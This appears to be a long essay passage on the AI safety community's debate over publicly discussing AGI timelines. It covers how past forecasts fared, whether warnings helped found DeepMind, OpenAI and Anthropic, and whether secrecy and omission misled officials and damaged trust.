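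Todd, who has written about AI timelines for years, published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. That August, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. He also expected AI to score 23% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, and it scored 53% a year early. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies were earning $100 billion by July.

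The largest mistake was about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

In early 2025, a researcher who kept quiet for fear of exaggerating and told reporters to trust the superforecasters would have misled them more than one who said that AI was about to improve very fast. *AI 2027* has also held up fairly well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, which they raised to about 75% in July. Todd estimated 70 to 90%. Even at 65%, the scenario's jump from fully automated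 programming to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, although Lifland and Kokotajlo expected other things to slow it down.

These results weaken the credibility argument but do not refute it. Todd scored test results, revenue and similar measures over a short period, whereas the 2023 warnings were about human extinction. The 2023 note was about 2028 and later, which is still to come. Todd also observed that AI had not yet had large effects on national income or employment, as he and most forecasters had expected. Someone who has never heard of FrontierMath may therefore see little change in their own town and conclude that the experts exaggerated.

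Famous predictions with dates attached have done worse. By mid-August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 12 predictions. The only one that had come true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. The site is anonymous, tracks the loudest claims and has settled very few of them, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But it is compatible with Todd's findings, because people can underestimate how fast AI is improving and still be wrong about the year in which it will do a particular dramatic thing.

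Silence can also deprive forecasters of credibility, because nobody gives them credit for a prediction they never heard. Three of the FHI staff in the 2017 exercise chose 2034, which now looks far better than most forecasts published at the time, but the exercise was private. One reader of the story about the 2018 talk wished that people in that position would publish a hash of their beliefs, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The hash does not reveal the text, but once the author releases the text, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that it has not been changed.

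Karnofsky did publish numbers in 2021, giving transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. By the end of 2025 he thought it more likely than not that it would arrive by about 2031. He admitted that the earlier forecast might have been bad, depending on how much he could have foreseen, but said that very few people had made equally specific forecasts that looked better.

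### Publicity may bring party politics and bad laws

Some people feared politicians' reaction more than the public's. When an issue becomes prominent, political parties tend to take opposite sides on it, which makes later agreement harder. Politicians under pressure may also rush to pass laws about the harms voters can see, and a bad law can be hard to repeal. If so, it might be better to talk to officials privately until there are good proposals to adopt.

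A commenter on the 2023 note warned that the public might turn against AI because of job losses and misinformation, and that governments might respond by restricting how businesses use it. Companies could then continue making AI more powerful, which is the research that people worried about AGI most want to slow down. Another EA Forum commenter feared that a pause on AI would do harm if the systems it stopped were never going to become dangerous and would have helped medical research. Karnofsky thought that just shouting "AI development should be illegal!" might do more harm than good, if only because people would associate important ideas with being annoying.

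But private conversations with officials have a serious drawback. Karnofsky thought people in and around government were especially likely to take a warning as a reason to build AI first. A private briefing gives them that warning with no journalists or voters present to ask whether a race is a good idea. Politicians will also hear about AI from companies, whose lobbyists have no reason to wait. If the people who fear AGI stay out of the debate, they will have less influence over any resulting laws.

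A campaigner can avoid part of the problem by supporting measures that make sense whether AGI is near or far. A law requiring companies to show that a powerful model is safe, for example, would not look foolish if AGI took until 2045. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models, argued that most new forecasts make no difference to someone with a strong plan. A plan that changes with every new estimate is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. This weakens the case for constantly discussing dates, but campaigners still have to persuade politicians that the matter is urgent enough to come before all their other work.

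### Talk of AGI may help companies sell it

AI companies benefit when investors and customers believe that AGI is near. A warning from an independent researcher may be more persuasive than an advertisement, because the researcher is not selling anything. By this reasoning, people who fear AGI help the companies raise money to build it when they say that it is close. One commenter in Yudkowsky's thread had a similar reaction to *AI 2027*, guessing that the title was somehow using hype or adding to it.

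Some of the excitement about AI is certainly hype. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* found real technical breakthroughs alongside inflated company valuations and widespread "AI washing", in which firms exaggerate how much AI their products contain. Warning that AI is dangerous can also add to the hype because, as Karnofsky noticed, people tend to assume that anything so dangerous must also be powerful.

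But a claim that helps a company can still be true. Todd's article did suit the companies, as the readers who accused him of believing company hype in 2025 said, but those readers would have made better predictions if they had believed it. By Todd's scoring, someone who had believed the companies' leaders and added a year to their timelines would have done better than the superforecasters.

It is also unclear how much talk of AGI has contributed to investment. One sceptic on the EA Forum, who thought the community greatly exaggerated AI's progress, read every analyst's report he could find and saw no sign that AGI was a serious consideration in any of them. The optimistic analysts expected AI to be a fairly normal extension of computers and the internet. If he was right, investors were paying for office software and customer service, and a safety researcher who kept quiet about AGI would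 have done very little to reduce investment.

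## Has public talk of AGI sped up its development?

Most investors may have ignored talk of AGI, but some founders of AI companies did not. Yudkowsky had spent years warning that AGI might kill everyone, yet in February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the tweet, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) printed in full, Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

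Altman should know why OpenAI started, but he probably also enjoyed saying it. According to the newsletter, he was responding to Yudkowsky, who two months earlier had more or less accused him and his peers of bringing about the end of humanity.

The tweet also combines three claims: that warnings influenced a founder, that without them nobody would have started that company or one much like it, and that the company brought AGI closer. A founder's emails can support the first claim, but the other two are about what would have happened otherwise, which emails can't show. Someone could accept everything said about Altman's motives and still think that Google would have built AGI just as soon.

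### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, describes how they found their first investor. Hassabis and Legg went to America to raise money, and Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by the organisation now called MIRI. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the technology investor Peter Thiel. Thiel was paying for the conference, according to LittleSis, a database about powerful people.

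So a man who feared AGI helped a company that wanted to build it, but he helped by making an introduction, and the founders' interest in AGI had not come from a warning. Legg told TIME that his forecast of AGI by 2028 went back to his days as a software engineer, when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looks forward to such machines. Legg took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate on AI in 2003, and he would still have read Kurzweil if everyone who feared AGI had kept quiet.

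It is harder to say whether DeepMind would have existed without Thiel. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have, which suggests that the founders could not easily have replaced him. By late 2012 he had stopped investing, partly because he thought the field had become too mainstream. Just over a year later, Google and Facebook were bidding for DeepMind. If Hassabis had failed to raise money in 2010, he might well have succeeded by 2013, so the introduction perhaps let DeepMind start two or three years earlier.

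DeepMind probably sped up AGI by less than that. It was one of several groups working on the same techniques, and around 2019 it fell behind for a while because it underestimated how much AI models would improve just by getting bigger. Its largest effect on the race may have been to frighten the people who started OpenAI.

### OpenAI

There is very good evidence that warnings influenced OpenAI's founders. On 3 August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). The following year, Sam Altman wrote in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. He also wrote that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued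 existence (quoted in Platformer, *Sam Altman's second thoughts*).

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had concluded almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI that December. Altman's email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and a forum user included it in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

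This is exactly the reaction that Karnofsky later worried about. The email is better evidence than Altman's tweet because it was private and written at the time. However, the archive contains only what the court case and OpenAI's blog posts made public, and the two sides were disputing OpenAI's original purpose.

Fear of a rival motivated Musk at least as much as fear of AI itself. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, as saying he worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". He had already invested in DeepMind, and he tried to buy it in early 2014, months before he recommended Bostrom's book. The book therefore can't have started his interest in AI, though it may have increased his fears.

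Yudkowsky instead blames a conference on what to do about the risk of an AI disaster. In a remark collected on the quotation site Quotewise, he says that OpenAI came out of it. If he is right, public silence would not have helped much, since the people at such conferences were already talking to one another.

The emails about pay suggest that a similar company without an AGI mission would have had trouble hiring researchers. In early 2016 OpenAI was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. One candidate who was close to accepting made $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in shares. People took pay cuts like that because they believed in the mission, which depended on the idea that AGI was coming and that it mattered who built it. Musk's funding depended on the same idea. He gave about $38 million, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum,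 2026).

The same emails show that large companies were already keen to hire AI researchers. Facebook had offered another of OpenAI's recruits about $1.25 million a year. Without OpenAI, most of these researchers would have worked on neural networks at Google or Facebook, so OpenAI's founders mainly moved researchers within the field rather than adding new ones.

Musk now believes that OpenAI sped up AI development. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with *The Economist*, he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then split off from it, and that the knock-on effects had accelerated AI, which he had not intended. He is hardly a neutral witness, since he had sued OpenAI, and a jury had found that May that he sued too late. But he was criticising his own decision, which makes the remark more believable. The remark is also convenient for him, because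 he went on to say that all roads seem to lead to acceleration, and if that is true, his own AI company, xAI, did no harm. Fortune (2023) reported that when he started xAI in 2023, he said the only choice left was to be "a spectator or a participant".

The best evidence that OpenAI brought AGI closer is that it bet on very large language models before DeepMind did, and then released ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled." Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby that this was wartime.

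Nobody knows how much sooner AGI will come as a result. Google introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and would presumably have built something similar eventually. Suppose somebody is 90% sure that warnings influenced OpenAI's founders, thinks there is an even chance that nobody would otherwise have started such a company, and guesses that the company brought AGI a year closer. The expected acceleration is 0.9 × 0.5 × 12, or 5.4 months. If the company brought AGI only three months closer, it drops to about six weeks. The emails support the 90%, but there is no comparably strong evidence for the other two numbers.

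People who feared AGI did object publicly to OpenAI's plans. Six days after the launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) criticised making AI freely available to everyone. Somebody sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders just over two weeks after it was published. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Nobody in the exchange suggested that they should stop trying to build AI.

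### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes both companies as founded on the idea of putting safety and the public good first. In The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk says Anthropic's founders left because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership. Musk may not be the best judge, since he left OpenAI in 2018 and dislikes Altman, but his explanation is compatible with Axios' account.

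If Amodei and his colleagues had not cared about safety, they would probably have stayed at OpenAI, and Anthropic would not exist. Its founding therefore depended on fears about AI more clearly than DeepMind's did. But they were insiders who had watched the models improve and hardly needed public warnings to learn that AGI might be near, so a norm of public silence would have done little to prevent Anthropic's founding.

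It is less clear that the split sped up AI development. The same people would otherwise have been improving OpenAI's models, and dividing a team can slow both halves down. But companies hurry when they have competitors. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product.

Anthropic did have such a product, the first version of Claude, but was holding it back, it says, to avoid speeding up the race. Its restraint didn't prevent the release it was worried about, and its silence may even have helped cause it, because such a rumour spreads more easily when a company hasn't said what it plans to do. OpenAI already had the technology, so the rumour probably brought the release forward by weeks or months.

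### *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

Two later publications reached far more people than the Singularity Summit ever did. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He took the dangers seriously, but he also argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, so he was partly recommending a race. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025. The fund's growth is evidence that talk of AGI influenced investment. But a fund that buys existing shares mostly pays the previous shareholders, and it helps AI companies only indirectly, by pushing up their share prices.

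In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The recommendation resembled Aschenbrenner's proposal, but this doesn't show that the commission got the idea from him. Altman had used the Manhattan Project comparison nine years earlier.

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and mentioned it in an interview that May. Asked about a pause, he wondered what would happen if America stopped and China did not. He may have had this concern before reading the scenario, since President Trump had made American dominance in AI official policy in January 2025.

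### Other reasons for the race

Much of the acceleration did not require anyone to believe in AGI. Neural networks became much more useful around 2012, when researchers found they could train them on cheap graphics chips made for video games. As chips improved, the same money bought larger networks, which turned out to work better. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that computers might also be too slow. University laboratories, Google and the chip makers were already working on both problems for ordinary scientific and commercial reasons.

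Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, even though talk of AGI had not convinced its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Hassabis turned the offer down because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Microsoft's motives were similarly ordinary when it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million in 2016. According to the draft terms, the purpose was to speed up deep learning on Microsoft's own cloud service and software.

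Commercial success has paid for most of the race since ChatGPT. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, according to a Fortune headline. That is nearly 800 times the $38 million Musk gave OpenAI, which he told the court had helped create an $800 billion company. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached $100 billion a year in revenue, by Todd's count.

These figures show that the race no longer depends on a few frightened donors, but those donors may still have been important, because a small sum can matter a great deal when nobody else is offering money. Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, but OpenAI managed to start on much less than it announced.

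Rivalry between America and China is the other usual explanation. Mallaby's history includes the view that this rivalry made it almost impossible to restrain the race among American companies, though the LessWrong reviewer was unsure whether that was Mallaby's opinion or Hassabis's. The reviewer didn't believe it, arguing that countries more hostile to each other than America and China are now have agreed to limit nuclear weapons, and that much of Mallaby's own analysis suggests Altman and Musk set off a race for reasons unrelated to China. That seems right about 2015, when the rival in Altman's email was Google, but it is less convincing about the present, when officials like Vance give China as their reason for not slowing down.

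### The effect of one more warning

In 2014, very few rich people took AGI seriously, and it took only a couple of them to start a company, so a single warning could matter a great deal if the right person read it. It was reasonable then to worry that a warning might inspire a billionaire to start an AI company, and something close to that did happen.

However, only near-total silence could have prevented this. Kurzweil was already telling people that intelligent machines were coming, and Legg gave his forecast in public in 2011. If Bostrom had not published *Superintelligence*, Musk would still have known about DeepMind and been just as angry about losing it to Google. If people who worried about AGI had kept quiet, the public would still have heard about AGI, but less about its dangers. The same companies might then have been run by people who had thought less about safety. Silence would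 have been the better choice in 2014 only if the warnings did more to start companies than to make their founders careful, and the evidence does not settle whether they did.

By 2020 the main companies, apart from Anthropic, already existed, and their researchers could see how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, so telling them that AGI might be near would have changed little. The people who could still be surprised were mostly in governments and large investment funds. Convincing them might have brought in far more money than Musk ever provided, or might have brought restrictions, and it was hard to know which. The case for choosing one's audience carefully was perhaps strongest then, although few politicians were listening.

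A safety researcher who warns that AGI could arrive soon is now unlikely to reveal anything new to governments and investors, because the people selling AI have already told them so. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which machine intelligence takes off beyond human control or prediction (Fortune, 2026). The same month Musk told *The Economist* that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years.

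The companies' leaders talk about danger too. When an interviewer reminded Musk that he had once put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, he answered that he still saw some risk, but that he could not stop AI and had decided to enjoy the ride. Someone who hears about the danger only from people like Musk will probably conclude that nothing can be done about it. If researchers who think governments could still slow AI down keep quiet, they leave that view unanswered.

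Public warnings about AGI could still speed up its development in some cases. An official who dismissed the companies' claims as advertising might believe a respected independent scientist and then demand a national AGI project. A warning could also reveal an idea for making AI more capable, even though Altman already talks publicly about the singularity. These risks are reasons to choose one's words and audience carefully, but much weaker reasons to say nothing about how near AGI is.

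## What has silence done to trust?

People who say little about AGI may avoid speeding it up, but they also give others reasons to doubt them. A donor may suspect fraud when a researcher expects AGI soon but won't explain why. An official may stop listening to an adviser after learning that she hid her real opinion, and outsiders may be suspicious of a community that works mostly in private.

### Claims that nobody can check

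In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor described conversations in which people feared that DeepMind, China or somebody else would soon develop AGI. They concluded that people who cared about safety had to develop it first and discuss strategy privately so that others would not get the wrong ideas. If anyone asked why they expected AGI soon, they said the reasons were secret too, because sharing them would help somebody build it.

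All of this could be true, but people with bad reasons, or none, could give the same answer, and a donor couldn't tell the difference. An investor has the same problem when a fund manager promises high returns from a secret strategy and says rivals would copy it if he explained it. Some honest managers do have secret strategies, but a swindler would also claim to have one.

One commenter objected strongly to the word "scam". Taylor seemed to be applying it to people who honestly reported biased reasoning, and he thought she would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was biased, like everyone else. Taylor replied that she did not know how conscious Bernard Madoff was of lying, but he had still run a pyramid scheme. Another reader added that Charles Ponzi started with a plausible plan and may have been too involved to stop by the time he found it could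 not work. A sincere researcher could similarly mistake a weak argument for a dangerous secret, and secrecy would keep others from correcting him. Most people think of a scam as deliberate, so the word was a poor choice, but Taylor's complaint does not depend on it.

The critic also thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias in the other direction. Many AI researchers in 2019 considered long timelines more respectable, and some feared losing their funding if excitement about AI collapsed. Taylor agreed that this pressure existed.

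A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, compared the question of when AGI would arrive to whether nuclear weapons were possible, a technical question on which physicists had private information. He thought secrecy about it was sensible, but admitted that it had a drawback. A researcher who privately believes that two techniques will combine to produce AGI may never hear that others have already tried combining them and failed.

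The nuclear comparison shows that honest people can have dangerous secrets, but it does not help a donor recognise such people. Szilárd's colleagues could judge his reasons for secrecy because they were physicists who knew about the same experiments, whereas MIRI's donors and some of its own staff had no comparable knowledge of its work.

Another commenter imagined a researcher, Alice, who cannot explain why a subject is dangerous without revealing the danger. If everyone assumes the worst of her, she must either leak the secret or accept undeserved damage to her reputation. Someone replied that Alice could argue from history or a hypothetical case, or could tell the secret to Carol, whom both she and her doubters trust, and let Carol report how dangerous it is. If Alice refused to do any of this, they added, she should lose some reputation, because she was probably wrong. A go-between like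 Carol is a good solution when one exists, and Conjecture's plan to use trusted outsiders as reviewers is similar. But a small community may have trouble finding someone who understands the research and whom outsiders trust.

Secrecy also makes the forecasts less reliable. A participant in the discussion distrusted reasoning that had not faced public criticism. He or she added that if a secret argument is likely to be wrong, publishing it is less dangerous, because a mistaken theory is unlikely to help anyone build AGI. The MIRI employee agreed. This should make people more willing to share reasons they are unsure of, although unsure people may also be the most reluctant to publish.

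Six years later, one participant who had been sceptical of the excitement wrote that she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects, and that its promoters had been right that people underrated it. So the people with secret reasons were closer to the truth than many of their critics. But donors in 2019 had no way to check the claim, so it would have been reasonable for them to reject it, even though it was roughly correct.

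### Did people hide their support for stopping AGI?

In October 2023, Conjecture's co-founders accused much of the AI safety community of lying (Leahy and Alfour, 2023, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*). They said they had talked to many people who privately thought that progress towards AGI should stop. These people considered a halt politically impossible, so they campaigned for weaker measures and avoided saying what they really wanted, in case officials took them less seriously. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.

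Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to take stronger precautions as its models become more dangerous, and to pause if it can't. They said many people endorsed these policies loudly while saying little about their belief that a sane world would stop. ARC, the research group Paul Christiano ran, had called the policies a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour said officials and others then told them they were in the minority, and that most of the community thought AI companies could safely continue.

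Silence could mislead officials without anybody saying anything false. Suppose 100 experts all support a law on scaling policies. Fifty of them would rather stop AGI altogether, but only five say so. An official who listens to all 100 will conclude that 5% want to stop, when the true figure is 50%. The five will look like extremists, and the next expert who agrees with them will have another reason to keep quiet.

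But Leahy and Alfour offered little evidence that so many people privately agreed with them. They relied mostly on private conversations, so readers had to trust them, much as MIRI's donors had to trust MIRI. They did name Christiano, whose silence they called the loudest. He replied that he had never hidden his views on the dangers of AI, and had often said that the risk would be lower if people could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would have significant downsides and be politically difficult, and he expected such an agreement to require clearer evidence of danger.

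Christiano's estimates were public. Around the time of the essay, a truck circled London's Parliament Square playing a video in which he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%. The truck belonged to ControlAI, which was campaigning against responsible scaling policies and against people who concealed their views. ControlAI did not at first disclose on its own website who ran it, but later named a director who also worked at Conjecture.

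Other people disagreed with Leahy and Alfour about what would work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who was friendly with many of the accused, guessed that well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%. He doubted that stopping companies from training larger models would help much if chips and methods kept improving. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years, but he opposed asking governments for a general pause because he did not think it would be good policy. His opposition was sincere, but someone who heard only about that would badly misunderstand how dangerous he thought AGI was.

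People can also openly campaign for their second choice. On the EA Forum copy of the essay, a reader gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because $15 is more likely to pass. This is dishonest only if the campaigner misleads people about preferring $20. Another reader, who worked in animal advocacy, doubted that any social movement would have succeeded if it had refused to compromise.

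Access to officials is valuable too. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Olivia, a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. She had once criticised policy staff much as Leahy and Alfour did, but had become more sympathetic to them. She had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned the risk of extinction. Explaining that risk also took a long time, so in meetings she was often tempted to mention it briefly and move on to the misuse of AI by terrorists or foreign adversaries.

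This is thin evidence that candour reduces access, since it rests on one second-hand story and the opinions of other staffers. But a meeting may last only 20 minutes, and spending them all on extinction leaves no time to discuss the bill. Olivia still thought that people who kept quiet about extinction were systematically misleading officials about how worried they were. Someone who gives a calm speech about balancing innovation and safety may say nothing false, but they don't sound like they think everybody might die.

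Habryka found Conjecture's accusation hard to take. He said that Alfour had earlier pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that public criticism harmed diplomacy with the company. Habryka and Alfour later discussed the request in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*. The request shows how tempting it is to protect a useful relationship, even for people who later condemned doing so, though it doesn't show that the accusation was wrong.

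### From silence to falsehood

Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will kill everyone, and would like governments to stop its development. A senator's aide asks the adviser what she thinks of a bill requiring AI companies to test their models. The adviser supports it and explains how the tests would work, without mentioning extinction.

Whether the adviser has misled the aide depends on what he would expect her to mention. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, observed that people leave out facts about themselves all the time. He takes iron supplements once a week, and most people who meet him wrongly assume he doesn't, but nobody would call him a liar for not correcting them. The adviser's opinion of AGI matters far more to the aide's question. If the aide later learns that she considered the bill hopelessly weak, he may reasonably feel she should have told him.

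Now suppose she defends the bill by talking only about terrorists who might use AI to make a biological weapon. She does worry about this, but the aide will think it is her main concern. He may then write a bill that requires tests of whether models give out recipes for viruses, but ignores whether they can escape human control. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* feared that attempts to look normal had already given people a misleading picture of the risk, leading to poor policies. This would do serious harm even if nobody ever discovered what the adviser had left out.

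She goes further if she calls the bill a sensible compromise between doing nothing and an extreme ban. She wants the ban herself, and calling it extreme encourages the aide to dismiss anyone who openly supports it. If he then asks whether AGI might kill everyone and she says no, she is lying. The hardest case is if she says "I don't know". Nobody knows for certain, but the aide will probably think she has no strong opinion.

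Something like this may have happened at a Senate hearing. A senator asked about apocalyptic risks from AI and how soon they might arise. Two witnesses played them down, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, answered that he didn't know. Habryka cited this as an example of hiding a view. Another LessWrong user first thought that Matheny was only expressing uncertainty about timing, but after discussing the exchange more closely, agreed that he seemed to have avoided the subject of risk on purpose. But none of them knew Matheny's private estimate, so he may have meant what he said.

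Sam Altman gave a vague answer at another hearing in May 2023. When a senator quoted his 2015 warning about the threat from superhuman AI and then asked about jobs, Altman talked about jobs. The scientist Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. He may have wanted to avoid causing alarm or to protect his company, but a viewer could not tell which.

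People who withhold information tend to judge themselves more kindly than their listeners do. Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* quotes a summary of seven experiments with 3,883 participants, which compared leaving something out with telling a lie meant to help the listener. Communicators often thought the omission was more ethical, while their listeners often thought the lie was. The adviser may therefore feel honest because she said nothing false, and not realise how betrayed the aide will feel. The experiments studied well-meant deception in general, so they don't show how a senator's aide would react to this omission.

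*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by a co-author of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, responds to readers who objected that lies of omission are not lies. One reader had argued that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" because leaving things out is not lying. But courts ask for the whole truth because a witness can do great damage without saying anything false. The aide has less protection than a court, since nobody will cross-examine the adviser.

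Yudkowsky intended meta-honesty to deal with exceptions to the rule against lying. Someone who follows it is at least as honest as an unusually honest person and, if asked, truthfully describes when they would lie or mislead. Yudkowsky warned that it was "not an escape hatch". People may not lie freely just because they would admit to it when asked, and they should be willing to defend every exception in public, even to people who have never heard of meta-honesty.

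This would help if the aide knew to ask the adviser whether she ever leaves out her most alarming opinions when she talks to politicians, because she would have to say yes. But an aide who has never heard of AGI is unlikely to think of the question. An adviser can also follow the rule and still mislead him by choosing which true facts to mention. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* makes this objection, pointing out that people select which true things to say every time they speak.

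A more reliable solution is to publish the full opinion where anyone can find it, and then campaign for whatever is feasible. The adviser could write on her organisation's website that she would prefer to stop AGI and supports the testing bill as a first step. She could still spend her 20 minutes on the bill. Some officials might refuse to meet her after reading the website, but those who did meet her would know what she wanted.

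### Hidden connections and closed doors

Some people in Washington hid their friendships as well as their opinions. Olivia said that several people working on AI policy had told her they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked how they knew each other, and had asked her to do the same. Habryka had heard of effective altruists who recruited one another into important policy jobs and punished people who talked openly about the connections.

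They had a reason to worry about appearances. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by a prominent effective altruist, Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed in a huge fraud in 2022. Olivia thought some of the resulting stigma was unfair, so she sympathized with people who did not volunteer their ties to effective altruism. But Habryka thought the public now had a very good reason to want to know who was connected to whom, because Bankman-Fried had also sought influence in Washington, and Habryka could not clearly distinguish his methods from those of other effective altruists there.

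Habryka also feared an "irrecoverable loss of trust" between the community and the public. If officials discovered that a close-knit group with strong shared beliefs had quietly gained influence in government, they might suspect anyone who seemed connected to it. He was glad that Politico had reported on the network, even though the articles were hostile. Olivia wished that its members had disclosed it first, and she thought the publicity had so far barely obstructed their work. That is some evidence against both Habryka's fear and the belief that secrecy was necessary.

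By 2026, the distrust came from several directions. A former Biden official, quoted by Transformer, said that Silicon Valley saw effective altruists as slightly to the right of the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while people on the left in Washington thought they were "the devil". The founder of a programme for AI safety video makers said that most other people's response was "Who are you guys?"

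Transformer argued that the community's preference for private meetings had left a vacuum that lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals were filling. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million. That money would probably have entered politics anyway, since companies lobby against rules they dislike whether or not their critics speak up. Silence more plausibly affected the other side of the debate. Voters already angry about job losses and data centres heard much less from people worried about extinction.

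The article also linked the vacuum to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about the existential risk from AI. Transformer suggested that such an attack may have been foreseeable when a community warned the public before building a broad movement that could turn people's anger into political action. One case cannot show this, and the suspect had clearly found plenty of public warnings. If anything, he lacked a peaceful way to act on them, which candour alone would not have provided.

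The commentator Anton Leicht opposed a mass movement. He thought the community's best assets were the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both. He also thought it might end up campaigning on other issues instead of extinction. But his argument is against populism, and experts can state their opinions plainly without organising a protest.

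### What experts thought had gone wrong

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) is the best-known attempt to collect the community's own criticisms, using interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Nine complained of too much abstract theory, eight said the community was too insular, and six thought it could communicate better with the wider world. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, because concern for safety had helped create three companies that might now be racing one another. Three said the community had underestimated what it could achieve through the public and policy.

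Few of them complained directly about secrecy. Ajeya Cotra thought that some researchers, such as those at MIRI, had been too secretive about their results. She saw secrecy as a sign of poor quality, because secret research gets little criticism and people with impressive results are more tempted to share them. The second reason applies less to MIRI, which had announced in advance that it would resist that temptation.

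Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, listed secrecy among the things the AI safety community did that looked like seeking power. Others included raising large sums, seeking influence in companies and governments, favouring people who shared its concerns for jobs, and recruiting high-school students. He said an outsider would find it hard to know how far to trust the community's stated motives, because a deliberate attempt to gain power would lead to the same behaviour. He thought the community should instead seek legitimacy by being open and competent.

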